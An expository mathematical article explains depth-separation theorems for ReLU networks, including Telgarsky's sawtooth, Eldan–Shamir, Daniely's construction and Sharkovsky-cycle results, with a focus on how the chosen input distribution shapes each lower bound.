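# How the Input Distribution Affects Depth-Separation Results for Neural Networks

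## What a depth-separation theorem says and where the input distribution enters

A feedforward neural network computes a function by passing its input through a series of layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of units in the largest hidden layer. Depth separation is the study of when extra width cannot make up for missing depth. A typical theorem shows that a small network with two hidden layers can approximate a particular function, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units to approximate it equally well.

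Most depth-separation theorems measure approximation error as an average over random inputs, so each result holds for a specific probability distribution over inputs. Under a different distribution, a shallow network may be able to approximate the same function easily, or the proof may fail, leaving open whether the separation still holds. How much a theorem implies about networks trained on real data therefore depends heavily on its distribution.

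### Networks, depth and width

The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ real numbers, and $d$ is the dimension. A neuron takes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The usual activation in this literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\max(0,t)$. A depth-2 ReLU network of width $m$ computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\max(0,\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i),$$

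which is one hidden layer of $m$ neurons followed by a linear output. Each neuron depends on $x$ only through the single number $\langle w_i,x\rangle$. Mathematicians call such a function a ridge function: it varies along one direction and stays constant along every perpendicular one. A depth-2 network is a sum of ridge functions, and most lower bounds against depth 2 exploit this. A depth-3 network applies a second layer of neurons to several such sums, and a depth-$k$ network has $k-1$ hidden layers. Papers count differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a survey, count hidden layers only, so their "1-layer" network has depth 2 here.

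A depth-2 network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if its width is unlimited. Mukherjee and Talukdar trace this universal approximation theorem to three nearly simultaneous papers of 1989. The theorem gives no useful bound on the number of neurons. One simple construction in their survey, with two hidden layers, divides the cube $[0,1]^d$ into cells of side $\delta$ and uses on the order of $(1/\delta)^d$ neurons. With cells of side 1/10 in 100 dimensions, that is about $10^{100}$ neurons. Depth separation is therefore always about network size, where "small" means polynomial in $d$ and "large" usually means exponential in $d$.

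### Three measures of error

The strictest demand on a network $N$ is exact agreement with the target function $f$ at every point of some region. A looser one limits the uniform error, the largest value of $|N(x)-f(x)|$ over the region. Neither involves a distribution. The third measure is an average. For a distribution $D$ over inputs, the mean squared error under $D$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(N(x)-f(x))^2\big].$$

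Some papers state the square root of this quantity, and a few use both. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) bounds the squared error from below and its square root from above. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) instead averages the absolute difference $|N(x)-f(x)|$. The choice hardly matters for constant errors, but when the squared error is $1/d^4$, its square root is $1/d^2$.

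### The logical form

A separation between depth $k$ and a greater depth $k'$ has this shape. For every large enough $d$ there exist a function $f$ and a distribution $D$ such that

1. some depth-$k'$ network of width polynomial in $d$ has small error under $D$, and
2. every depth-$k$ network whose width is below some much larger bound has error at least $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

The theorem of Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, is a good example. For each sufficiently large dimension $d$, it gives a probability distribution $\mu$ and a function $g$ with values between −2 and 2. A depth-3 network of width proportional to $d^{19/4}$ computes $g$, but every depth-2 network of width at most $ce^{cd}$ approximates $g$ with mean squared error at least $c$ under $\mu$, where $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $d$.

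Because of the order of the quantifiers, every narrow depth-2 network must approximate the function poorly under the same distribution, which is a strong requirement. But the prover chooses that distribution, and may choose it to suit both the function and the proof technique. The result does not automatically extend to other distributions. For example, if $D$ puts all its probability on one point, a constant function has zero error for any target.

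Depth-separation theorems also differ in ways other than the input distribution, such as the accuracy they show narrow depth-2 networks cannot reach. Eldan and Shamir rule out a constant error. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, treat a much simpler function, the indicator of a ball, but rule out only squared errors below order $1/d^4$. For large $d$, their theorem does not rule out a narrow depth-2 network with error 0.01.

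Another is the steepness of $f$, measured by its Lipschitz constant $L$. The values of $f$ at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. If a function of one variable is constant outside $[-R,R]$, a depth-2 network with width of order $RL/\delta$ can approximate it to uniform error $\delta$. A one-variable target can therefore require exponential width only if $R$, $L$ or $1/\delta$ is exponential.

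Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) point out in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* that steepness, accuracy and the size of the domain are also interchangeable. If $f$ has steepness $L$, dividing it by $L$ gives a function of steepness 1 and divides the squared error by $L^2$. Stretching the inputs by a factor of $L$ and using $f(x/L)$ also gives steepness 1 and leaves the error unchanged, but the distribution then covers a region $L$ times as wide. If any of the three grows with $d$, it is hard to tell whether dimension itself causes the difficulty.

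Many lower bounds also limit the size of the shallow network's weights. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) allows weights up to an exponential size, while Eldan and Shamir's theorem needs no limit. An exponential limit matters for which distributions a proof can handle, though it is mild in practice because trained networks do not have weights anywhere near $2^{100}$.

Finally, the greater depth may be fixed or may grow. Telgarsky compares networks of $k$ layers with networks of about $2k^3$ layers, so the gap grows with $k$. Comparing fixed depths, such as 2 and 3, is a different problem. Vardi and Shamir (2020) reported in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* that nobody had separated two constant depths both greater than 2, and they linked most such separations to old open problems about circuits. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*,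 has since separated every depth $k$ from $k+1$, using a distribution that lies exponentially far from the origin. The table compares these choices and includes a theorem from Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, a sequel to the 2019 paper of the same short title.

| Theorem | Depths compared | Input distribution | Steepness of target | Limit on shallow weights |
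|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telgarsky | $k$ and about $2k^3$ | uniform on the solid cube | exponential in depth | none |
| Eldan and Shamir | 2 and 3 | heavy-tailed, built for the proof | polynomial in $d$ | none |
| Daniely | 2 and 3 | uniform on pairs of points on a sphere | polynomial in $d$ | exponential |
| Safran and colleagues (2024) | 2 and 3 | clustered, inside the unit ball | constant | exponential |
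| Bortolotto and colleagues | 2 and 3 | standard Gaussian | of order $d$ at typical inputs | subexponential |
| Safran | $k$ and $k+1$ | small cubes, exponentially far out | constant | none |

### Which bounds say more

An average can never exceed a maximum, so the mean squared error under any $D$ is at most the square of the uniform error over the region where $D$ lives. If every narrow network has a large average error, then every narrow network also has a large uniform error. The converse fails. Safran and Shamir give the step function as an example, equal to 0 for $x<0$ and 1 for $x\ge 0$. A ReLU network is continuous and the step is not, so the uniform error is at least 1/2 at every width and every depth. Yet two neurons produce a ramp,

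$$N(x)=\frac{\max(0,x+\delta)-\max(0,x)}{\delta},$$

that differs from the step only between $-\delta$ and 0. Its mean squared error under the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]$ is $\delta/6$, as small as one likes. The uniform-error lower bound is true, but it reflects a sliver of inputs that a random draw almost never hits.

Lower bounds for exact computation require proving even less. Safran notes that no depth-2 ReLU network of any width equals the maximum of three numbers everywhere, although by universal approximation depth-2 networks can come as close to it as desired on any bounded region. In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) construct a function on $\{0,1\}^n$ that a constant-width network of depth $n+1$ computes exactly, and prove that any network of depth $r$ and width $w$ that computes it exactly must have $w^r$ at least of order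 $2^n$. They note that this bound depends on infinite precision, because if the output is truncated to exponentially fine precision, a polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit of threshold gates computes it.

For upper bounds, the ranking is reversed, because a network with small uniform error on a region also has small average error under every distribution on that region. Safran and colleagues (2019) prove that every function of steepness 1 that depends only on the length of $x$ has a depth-2 approximation with uniform error $\varepsilon$ on the unit ball, and that the width is polynomial in $d$ for constant $\varepsilon$. Approximating such a function to constant accuracy at depth 2 therefore does not require exponential width under any distribution on the ball.

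*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) covers all functions of steepness 1, but only in average error under the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]^d$. This result does not rule out a smooth function that is hard under some other distribution, and Safran and colleagues (2024) found one. Their theorem also pairs a uniform-error guarantee for the depth-3 network with an average-error lower bound for depth 2, which is the most informative combination of bounds.

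### Hardness needs many distinct inputs

Under some distributions, no target function can give a depth separation. Suppose $D$ puts all its probability on $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, with arbitrary target values $y_1,\dots,y_n$. For almost any direction $v$, the projections $t_i=\langle v,x_i\rangle$ all differ, so we can number the points so that $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$. We then use $n$ neurons $\max(0,\langle v,x\rangle-b_i)$, with $b_1$ below $t_1$ and each later $b_i$ strictly between $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$.

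At $x_1$ only the first neuron is nonzero, so its output weight can be set to give $y_1$. At $x_2$ only the first two are nonzero, so the second output weight can be set to correct the first neuron's error. Each further neuron is zero at all the earlier points, so setting the $i$-th output weight to fit $y_i$ leaves the outputs at $x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}$ unchanged. After $n$ steps the network matches every value exactly. It uses $d$ numbers for $v$, $n$ biases and $n$ output weights, for a total of $2n+d$ parameters, a figure that Yang and Yang (2026) credit to Zhang and colleagues in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*.

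*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) proves that $n$ neurons suffice to fit any target values at $n$ points, for any activation that is not a polynomial. A neuron's outputs on the $n$ points form a vector of length $n$. As the neuron's weights vary, these vectors span the whole $n$-dimensional space, so some $n$ of them form a basis, and every list of target values is a linear combination of those $n$. The paper also proves that $4\lceil n/d\rceil$ ReLU neurons suffice when no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of the points.

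Depth reduces the number of parameters needed for memorisation, but far less than exponentially. For a fixed dimension, and for $n$ reasonably well-separated points with labels from a modest finite set, Yang and Yang build constant-width networks that memorise the points with on the order of $\sqrt{n\log n}$ parameters, rather than $n$.

So a lower bound exponential in $d$ requires a distribution spread over exponentially many points. The Boolean cube $\{0,1\}^d$ meets this requirement because it has $2^d$ corners, and memorising them all this way takes $2^d$ neurons. The spread need not be smooth or even. In the theorem of Safran and colleagues (2024), most of the probability is close to a discrete set of exponentially many points. A training set is a distribution on $n$ points, so a depth-2 network of width $n$ can fit it perfectly, whatever function generated the labels. Depth separation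 therefore concerns the error on inputs outside the sample.

### Moving a lower bound to another distribution

Suppose a theorem proves hardness under $\mu$ and the distribution of interest is $\nu$. There is a simple sufficient condition for carrying the bound across. If some constant $c>0$ satisfies $\nu(A)\ge c\,\mu(A)$ for every set $A$ of inputs, then for every network $N$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(N-f)^2\big]\;\ge\;c\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(N-f)^2\big],$$

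because the squared error is never negative and $\nu$ gives each region at least $c$ times the weight that $\mu$ gives it. A lower bound of $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$ becomes $c\varepsilon$ under $\nu$, for networks of the same depth and width. Mixtures are the easiest case. If a tenth of all inputs come from $\mu$ and the rest from anywhere at all, $c$ is 1/10 and the bound loses a factor of ten. The rule covers only the lower bound, and a full separation under $\nu$ also needs a deeper network that does well under $\nu$.

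Take one coordinate first, with $\mu$ uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $\nu$ the standard Gaussian. The uniform density is 1/2. On that interval the Gaussian density is smallest at the endpoints, where it equals $\varphi(1)=e^{-1/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 0.242$. The best constant is the ratio,

$$c=2\varphi(1)\approx 0.484.$$

A squared error of at least 0.1 under the uniform distribution therefore implies one of at least 0.048 under the Gaussian. Rescaling the interval to $[-a,a]$ does not improve this bound, because the constant becomes $2a\varphi(a)$, which is largest at $a=1$.

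The uniform distribution on $[-1,1]^d$ and the standard Gaussian on $\mathbb{R}^d$ are both products over coordinates, so the constants multiply and $c\approx 0.484^d$. At $d=100$ this is about $3\times10^{-32}$. The theorem still holds, but it rules out only errors too small to matter. A sharper inequality would not fix this, because a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions lands inside $[-1,1]^{100}$ with probability of about $3\times10^{-17}$. A network could be wrong by 1 at every point of the cube and add almost nothing to its average error under the Gaussian. Hardness under a high-dimensional Gaussian therefore needs its own proof, which Bortolotto and colleagues supply for one radial function.

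Targets that depend on $x_1$ alone, such as Telgarsky's sawtooth, are an exception. Fixing the other coordinates at any values leaves a one-variable network of the same depth and no greater width, so the one-coordinate comparison applies on every line parallel to the $x_1$-axis. Averaging over these lines keeps the factor at 0.484 in any dimension, as long as $x_1$ is independent of the other coordinates and the lower bound holds for arbitrary weights.

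No such factor $c$ exists between the uniform distributions on the unit sphere and on the solid cube $[-1,1]^d$. The sphere has zero volume, so the cube's distribution gives it probability 0, while the sphere's own distribution gives it probability 1, and the condition would require $0\ge c$. The condition also fails in the other direction, because the sphere's distribution gives probability 0 to the rest of the cube. The same argument applies to the corners of the Boolean cube, which also have zero volume. A continuous network that is wrong at a point of the sphere is also wrong nearby, but this doesn't solve the problem when the weights are unbounded, because the region of error can then be arbitrarily thin.

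Cutting off a distribution's tail causes a similar problem. Eldan and Shamir's distribution has heavy tails, and their theorem does not automatically carry over to a truncated version, because the condition fails on the discarded part, where the truncated distribution has no mass. Safran explains that a ReLU network with unrestricted weights can grow at any linear rate, so all of its squared error might come from the tail that the truncation removes.

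## Telgarsky's sawtooth and the uniform distribution on the cube

The simplest function known to be hard for shallow networks to approximate is a zigzag in a single coordinate. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem uses it as the target, with inputs distributed uniformly on the solid cube $[0,1]^d$. The proof is mostly counting, so it is easy to find the step that uses the distribution and to work out what happens under a different one.

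### Building the sawtooth

The building block is the triangle map, also known as the tent map:

$$h(x)=\max\Big(0,\;2\max(0,x)-4\max\big(0,x-\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

Between 0 and 1/2 only the first inner neuron is active, so $h(x)=2x$. At 1/2 the second neuron becomes active and changes the slope from 2 to −2, so $h(x)=2-2x$ until the graph reaches 0 at $x=1$. The outer maximum keeps $h$ at 0 for $x>1$, so the graph is a single tooth of height 1.

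Applying $h$ to its own output gives a function with two teeth. For $x$ between 0 and 1/4, $h(x)=2x$ is at most 1/2, so $h(h(x))=4x$. For $x$ between 1/4 and 1/2, $h(x)$ is above 1/2, so $h(h(x))=2-4x$. These two pieces form a complete tooth on the left half of the interval. On the right half, $h(x)$ takes the same values in reverse order, which produces the second tooth.

Composing any function $g$ on $[0,1]$ with $h$ likewise gives two copies of $g$, each at half the width. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1/2, $h(x)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $g(h(x))$ traces the first copy. As $x$ goes from 1/2 to 1, $h(x)$ falls back to 0, so the second copy is a mirror image. Each composition therefore doubles the number of teeth, and $h^K$ has $2^{K-1}$ teeth, each of width $2^{1-K}$, with sides of slope $\pm2^K$.

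On $[0,1]$ the outer maximum has no effect, because the expression inside it is never negative there. Without it, each copy of $h$ is a hidden layer of two neurons, and composing $K$ copies gives a depth-$(K+1)$ network of width 2. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce 512 teeth, which have 1,023 bends strictly between 0 and 1. Each neuron in a depth-2 ReLU network adds at most one bend, so a depth-2 network needs at least 1,023 neurons to match the teeth exactly. An eleventh copy of $h$ adds two neurons to the deep network and roughly doubles the minimum for the shallow one.

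### Counting crossings

Exact agreement is too strict a test, so the theorem needs an argument about approximation, for which Telgarsky uses the crossing number. The crossing number $\mathrm{Cr}(f)$ is the number of intervals left when the line is cut wherever $f$ switches between being at least 1/2 and being below 1/2. A single ReLU has crossing number 2, and $h^K$ has $2^K+1$, because it is above 1/2 once per tooth and below 1/2 between the teeth and at both ends.

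Suppose $f$ crosses often and $g$ seldom. Within any one of $g$'s intervals, $g$ stays on one side of 1/2 while $f$ keeps switching. If $j$ of $f$'s intervals fit inside, $g$ is on the wrong side throughout at least $(j-1)/2$ of them. The only intervals of $f$ that fit inside none of $g$'s are those that contain a point where $g$ switches, and $g$ has at most $\mathrm{Cr}(g)-1$ such points. Adding up gives

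$$\text{share of } f\text{'s intervals where } g \text{ is wrong throughout}\;\ge\;\frac12\left(1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cr}(g)}{\mathrm{Cr}(f)}\right).$$

If $f$ has 1,025 intervals and $g$ has 100, then $g$ is on the wrong side throughout at least 413 of them.

The second step bounds the crossings of a shallow network. Along a line, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Adding two piecewise linear functions pools their bends, so the numbers of pieces add. Composing them can multiply the numbers, because each piece of the inner function may sweep across every piece of the outer one. Polynomials behave similarly: adding two of them cannot raise the degree above the larger one, while composing them multiplies the degrees. For a ReLU network with $l$ layers and $N$ nodes in total, Telgarsky's bound is

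$$\mathrm{Cr}(g)\;\le\;2\left(\frac{2N}{l}\right)^{l}.$$

The bound on crossings has the width in its base and the depth in its exponent. It is 2 million for 1,000 nodes in two layers and about $2\times10^{23}$ for the same number of nodes in ten layers.

The sawtooth supplies the third step, since it reaches $2^K+1$ crossings with a number of nodes proportional to $K$.

### The 2016 and 2015 theorems

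For the 2016 theorem, take $K=k^3+4$ copies of $h$ and apply them to the first coordinate, so that $f(x)=h^K(x_1)$. Telgarsky keeps the outer maximum and counts each copy as two layers and three nodes, which gives $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ nodes. For every $k\ge1$ and every dimension $d\ge1$, each ReLU network $g$ with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ nodes satisfies

$$\int_{[0,1]^d}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx\;\ge\;\frac1{64}.$$

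The count of $k$ layers includes the output node, so it corresponds to depth $k$.

The constant can be computed on a line where only $x_1$ varies and $x_2,\dots,x_d$ are fixed. The crossing bound gives $g$ at most $2^{K-2}$ crossings on this line, so by the inequality above, $g$ stays on the opposite side of 1/2 from $f$ throughout at least a quarter of $f$'s intervals. On each of those intervals, $|f-g|$ is at least $|f-1/2|$, and the area between the sawtooth and the level 1/2 is a triangle of height 1/2 and base $2^{-K}$ (half that base at the two ends). There are about $2^K/4$ such triangles, each with area $2^{-K}/4$, for a total close to 1/16. Telgarsky rounds more loosely and gets 1/64. The same bound holds for every choice of $x_2,\dots,x_d$, so it also holds after averaging over them.

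For comparison, a network that always outputs 1/2 has an average absolute error of 1/4. An average absolute error of at least 1/64 implies a mean squared error of at least 1/4096, so the theorem gives a constant lower bound for both kinds of error.

The theorem uses $k^3$ because it covers more than ReLU networks. It also allows sums of decision trees and networks whose nodes take maxima or compute piecewise polynomials, whose degrees compound from layer to layer. For ReLU networks alone, the crossing bound is at most $2^{k^2+2}$, and the same calculation works with $k^2+4$ copies of $h$.

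An earlier version is simpler still. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, replaced the continuous distribution with $n=2^k$ evenly spaced points $0,1/n,2/n,\dots$ carrying alternating labels 0 and 1. A network predicts label 1 where its output is at least 1/2. A network with two nodes in each of $2k$ layers gets every label right, while a ReLU network with $l$ layers of $m$ nodes mislabels at least a fraction

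$$\frac{n-4(2m)^l}{3n}$$

of the points. This is at least 1/6 whenever $m\le2^{(k-3)/l-1}$.

The proof is a pigeonhole argument. A function with $p$ linear pieces divides the line into at most $2p$ intervals on which its predicted label is constant. At least $n-4p$ of the points lie in intervals that hold three or more points, and since the labels alternate, at least a third of those points are mislabeled. A depth-2 network with $m$ neurons has at most $m+1$ pieces. When $k=20$, there are 1,048,576 points, and any depth-2 network with up to 131,071 neurons mislabels at least a sixth of them, while a network with twenty hidden layers of two neurons each can label them all correctly.

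The deep network uses the map $h$ to fold the input, sending $i/n$ and $(n-i)/n$ to the same value. These two points have the same label because $n$ is even, so one copy of $h$ reduces the task on $n$ points to the same task on about half as many. In a depth-2 network, an extra neuron adds one bend, which corrects only a constant number of points. Since $n$ neurons can memorise any labels on $n$ points, the minimum at depth 2 is between roughly $n/8$ and $n$ neurons.

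### What the uniform distribution contributes

The crossing argument does not depend on the input distribution. It shows that a narrow network gets a fixed share of the sawtooth's intervals wrong, but not which ones, and the network's weights can be chosen to put the errors wherever they add least to the average error. The count of wrong intervals translates into an average error only if the intervals have similar probabilities. The teeth all have the same width, so under the uniform distribution each has probability $2^{1-K}$, and moving the errors to different teeth does not reduce the average error.

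Equal spacing is special to the triangle map. The quadratic $4x(1-x)$ also has a single peak of height 1 on $[0,1]$, and composing it with itself also doubles the peaks, but they crowd together near 0 and 1. Telgarsky has a more general theorem for maps like this. It applies to any continuous map that rises strictly from 0 at $x=0$ to a single peak of height 1 and then falls strictly to 0 at $x=1$. For each such map and each $K$, there are two distributions under which every network with at most $2^{K-2}$ crossings along each line parallel to the $x_1$-axis fails:

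- Under a uniform distribution on $2^K+1$ points, where the composed function is alternately 0 and 1, the average absolute error is at least 1/8.
- Under a distribution with positive density on the whole cube, it is at least 1/32. Half the probability is in narrow bands of equal weight around the same values of $x_1$.

Both distributions are built from the target function, so the theorem does not cover a distribution chosen independently of the target. Telgarsky notes that the theorem does not quite imply the result for the uniform distribution on the cube.

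### Changing the distribution

Only the lower bound needs checking under a new distribution. With the outer maxima, the deep network equals the sawtooth at every input, so its error is zero under any distribution.

For the lower bound, suppose that for any values of the other coordinates, $x_1$ has density at least $c$ on some interval of length $\ell$ inside $[0,1]$. About $\ell2^K$ of the sawtooth's intervals lie there. A network with a quarter as many crossings is wrong on at least about a quarter of those intervals, so its average error is at least about $c\ell/16$. This bound is proportional to $c\ell$, which is a lower bound on the probability of the interval of length $\ell$. The number of teeth in that interval is proportional to $\ell$, so each halving of $\ell$ requires one more composition to keep that number the same.

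For Gaussian inputs, the one-coordinate transfer rule from the previous section multiplies Telgarsky's lower bound of 1/64 by 0.242 on $[0,1]$, giving about 0.0038 in any dimension.

On the unit sphere, a line parallel to the $x_1$-axis meets the sphere in at most two points, so we can't fix the other coordinates and vary only $x_1$. We can instead use half great circles from one pole of the $x_1$-axis to the other. Along such an arc, $x_1=\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle from the equator, and the input to a first-layer neuron has the form $A\cos\theta+B\sin\theta+C$. This expression has at most two zeros on a circle unless it vanishes identically, so each ReLU cuts a piece into at most three parts instead of two. The bound on the number of pieces grows from $(2m)^l$ to $(3m)^l$, with depth still in the exponent.

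The scale also changes. A coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so most of the distribution covers only a fraction $1/\sqrt d$ of the teeth. The density is higher there, at least about $0.242\sqrt d$ on $[0,1/\sqrt d]$ for large $d$, so $c\ell$ is about the same as in the Gaussian case. Restoring the number of teeth covered takes about $\tfrac12\log_2 d$ extra compositions, or about seven when $d = 10{,}000$.

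The separation disappears on the Boolean cube $\{0,1\}^d$. The first coordinate is always 0 or 1, and the sawtooth is 0 at both, so the zero function matches it perfectly. The separation also disappears if we apply the sawtooth to the whole input, read as a binary fraction $\sum_i x_i2^{-i}$. This maps the $2^d$ corners to the evenly spaced points of the 2015 problem, but $h^d$ of the fraction is the last bit $x_d$, which is a linear function of the input. The crossing bound does not apply because the corners do not lie on a single line in $\mathbb{R}^d$.

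If all the probability lies on $N$ teeth, a depth-2 network can fit just those teeth with at most $3N$ neurons, one for each bend. A small depth-2 network also suffices when $x_1$ takes few values. For example, an eight-bit pixel takes only 256 values, so 256 neurons can match any function of that pixel, however many times the triangle map is composed.

The argument also works for many other distributions because the teeth are exponentially narrow. A density that varies over distances of order 1, or even $1/\sqrt d$, is almost constant across a tooth of width $2^{1-K}$, so neighbouring teeth have nearly equal probability. Stretching or squeezing the axis doesn't change crossing numbers, so the distribution matters only through the probability it gives to each tooth. The hardness disappears only if the distribution is concentrated on a few teeth or a few values, or lies outside the teeth.

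This robustness depends on a slope of $2^K$ and on growing depth. Mukherjee and Talukdar emphasise that the separation appears even in one dimension and comes from repeated composition, not high-dimensional geometry. For two fixed depths, the same counting argument gives only a polynomial gap. A depth-3 network of width $m$ can produce on the order of $m^2$ pieces, which a depth-2 network can match with on the order of $m^2$ neurons. An exponential gap between depths 2 and 3 must come from the input dimension.

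### Slopes, cycles and the growth of oscillations

If the triangle is lower, composing the map with itself may not add any teeth. Consider the tent map with slope $\mu$, equal to $\mu x$ up to 1/2 and $\mu(1-x)$ after it. When $\mu=1$, its values never exceed 1/2, and the map leaves inputs in that range unchanged, so further compositions do nothing and the graph keeps its single tooth. Chatziafratis, Panageas and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem*, asked which property of a map makes the number of oscillations grow exponentially under repeated composition. Their answer uses cycles, which are sets of points that the map visits in turn before returning to the start.

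With slope 2, the points 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9 form a cycle of length 3. Let $I$ be the interval from 2/9 to 4/9 and $J$ the interval from 4/9 to 8/9. The map stretches $I$ over all of $J$, and stretches $J$ over both $I$ and $J$. If the $t$-fold composition crosses $I$ at least $a$ times and $J$ at least $b$ times, the next composition crosses $I$ at least $b$ times and $J$ at least $a+b$ times. Starting from one crossing each, the counts for $J$ are the Fibonacci numbers 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which grow by a factor approaching the golden ratio, about 1.618. The crossings grow at least this fast for any continuous map of an interval to itself with a cycle of length 3.

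The mathematician Oleksandr Sharkovsky proved in 1964 that some cycle lengths force others. He put the whole numbers in the order

$$3,\,5,\,7,\dots,\;2\cdot3,\,2\cdot5,\dots,\;4\cdot3,\,4\cdot5,\dots,\;8,\,4,\,2,\,1,$$

and a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of one length has cycles of every length that comes later. A cycle of length 3 therefore forces all the others. Chatziafratis and colleagues prove that a cycle whose length is not a power of two makes the oscillations grow exponentially, and that suitably chosen points then give narrow shallow networks a classification error of at least 1/4. If every cycle length is a power of two, growth can be slow or absent. The map $1-x$ has cycles of length 2, and its compositions never have more than one linear piece.

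In a follow-up paper, *Better Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks through the lens of Dynamical Systems*, Chatziafratis, Nagarajan and Panageas (2020) computed the slopes at which particular odd cycles appear in tent maps. The table adds the number of linear pieces each slope guarantees after 40 compositions.

| Slope | Shortest odd cycle longer than 1 | Pieces after 40 compositions |
|---|---|---|
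| 1 | none | 2 |
| 1.2 | none | at least 1,470 |
| 1.465 | 7 | at least about 4 million |
| 1.513 | 5 | at least about 16 million |
| 1.618 | 3 | at least about 230 million |
| 2 | 3 | about 1.1 trillion |

The guarantee follows from the slope alone. After $t$ compositions, every piece has slope $\pm\mu^t$ and stays between 0 and 1, so it is at most $\mu^{-t}$ long, and covering the interval takes at least $\mu^t$ pieces. This contradicts a remark in the 2020 paper that oscillations stop growing exponentially below slope $\sqrt2$, where tent maps have no odd cycles longer than 1. At slope 1.2, growth is slow but still exponential. Cycle length is a convenient certificate of hardness, but it is sensitive to small changes in slope. The cycle of length 3 vanishes as soon as the slope drops below 1.618, while the guaranteed growth rate falls only slightly.

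Average error under the uniform distribution depends on the width of the oscillations as well as their number. Suppose a map has steepest slope $L$, and the number of oscillations grows like $\rho^t$ when the map is applied $t$ times. Chatziafratis and colleagues show that each oscillation then has width at least of order $L^{-t}$. If $L=\rho$, as for the tent maps with slopes 1.465, 1.513 and 1.618, the oscillations fill a constant share of the interval and narrow shallow networks have a constant average error. If $L>\rho$, the guaranteed share shrinks like $(\rho/L)^t$, and the oscillations may be confined to a region that almost never contains a uniform random input.

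The 2020 paper also reports an experiment with the slope-1.618 map, using networks with 20 neurons per layer and one to five hidden layers. Training error generally fell with depth when the map was composed eight times, but stayed close to the theoretical lower bound when it was composed 40 times. The 40-fold case provides little evidence about depth, because a constant output also has constant error there, and no realistic training set could resolve 200 million oscillations.

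How fast oscillations grow under repeated composition depends on the order in which a cycle visits its points, as well as on the cycle's length. *Expressivity of Neural Networks via Chaotic Itineraries beyond Sharkovsky's Theorem* (Sanford and Chatziafratis, 2021) compares two single-peaked maps that cycle through 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. If the cycle visits the points in increasing order, the oscillations grow by a factor of at least 1.839 per composition. If it goes from 1/5 to 3/5, then 2/5, then 4/5, and the map has no cycle of length 8, growth is only polynomial. In that case, a depth-2 network with width of order $k^3/\varepsilon$ can approximate the $k$-fold composition to uniform error $\varepsilon$. For increasing cycles, the guaranteed rate rises with the length of the cycle and approaches 2, the maximum for a single-peaked map.

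*Depth-Width Trade-offs for Neural Networks via Topological Entropy* (Bu, Zhang and Luo, 2020) expresses the same trade-off in terms of topological entropy, which for maps like these is the logarithm of the growth rate of the number of oscillations. The entropy of a ReLU network with $l$ layers of $m$ nodes is at most of order $l\log m$, which is the logarithmic form of Telgarsky's rule that width appears in the base and depth in the exponent.

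Oscillations can also be too small to make a function hard to approximate. Sanford and Chatziafratis construct a map with a cycle of length 3 whose tenfold composition has as many oscillations as the cycle guarantees, but none higher than 0.1. A depth-2 network of constant width approximates this composition to within 0.1 everywhere, and the construction also works for any smaller height. They exclude such cases by requiring the map to be symmetric and concave with a single peak. If such a map has an increasing cycle, its repeated compositions have exponentially many oscillations of height at least 1/18. For a family of tent maps whose slopes match the growth rates of increasing cycles, they also prove a constant lower bound on the average error under the uniform distribution.

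## Daniely's sine of an inner product and the uniform distribution on spheres

To separate depth 2 from depth 3 exponentially, a target has to combine many coordinates at once. The target in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* does this with an inner product. The input is a pair of points $x$ and $x'$ on the unit sphere in $\mathbb{R}^d$, independent and uniformly distributed, so the network receives $2d$ numbers. The target is

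$$F(x,x')=\sin\big(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle\big).$$

The proof splits both the target and the network into parts of different polynomial degree and shows that a single neuron has almost no overlap with the target's high-degree part.

### Reducing the target to one variable

Rotating both points together changes neither their inner product nor their joint distribution. We can therefore turn $x'$ onto the first coordinate axis, and $\langle x,x'\rangle$ becomes the first coordinate of a uniform point on the sphere. Its density on $[-1,1]$ is

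$$\mu_d(t)=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt\pi\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2},$$

with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. In 100 dimensions, the inner product of two random points lies between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95% of the time.

The mean squared difference between two functions of $\langle x,x'\rangle$ is now an integral over one variable, weighted by $\mu_d$. The natural building blocks for such functions are the $d$-dimensional Legendre polynomials, which start with $P_0=1$ and $P_1(t)=t$ and continue by the rule

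$$P_n(t)=\frac{2n+d-4}{n+d-3}\,t\,P_{n-1}(t)-\frac{n-1}{n+d-3}\,P_{n-2}(t).$$

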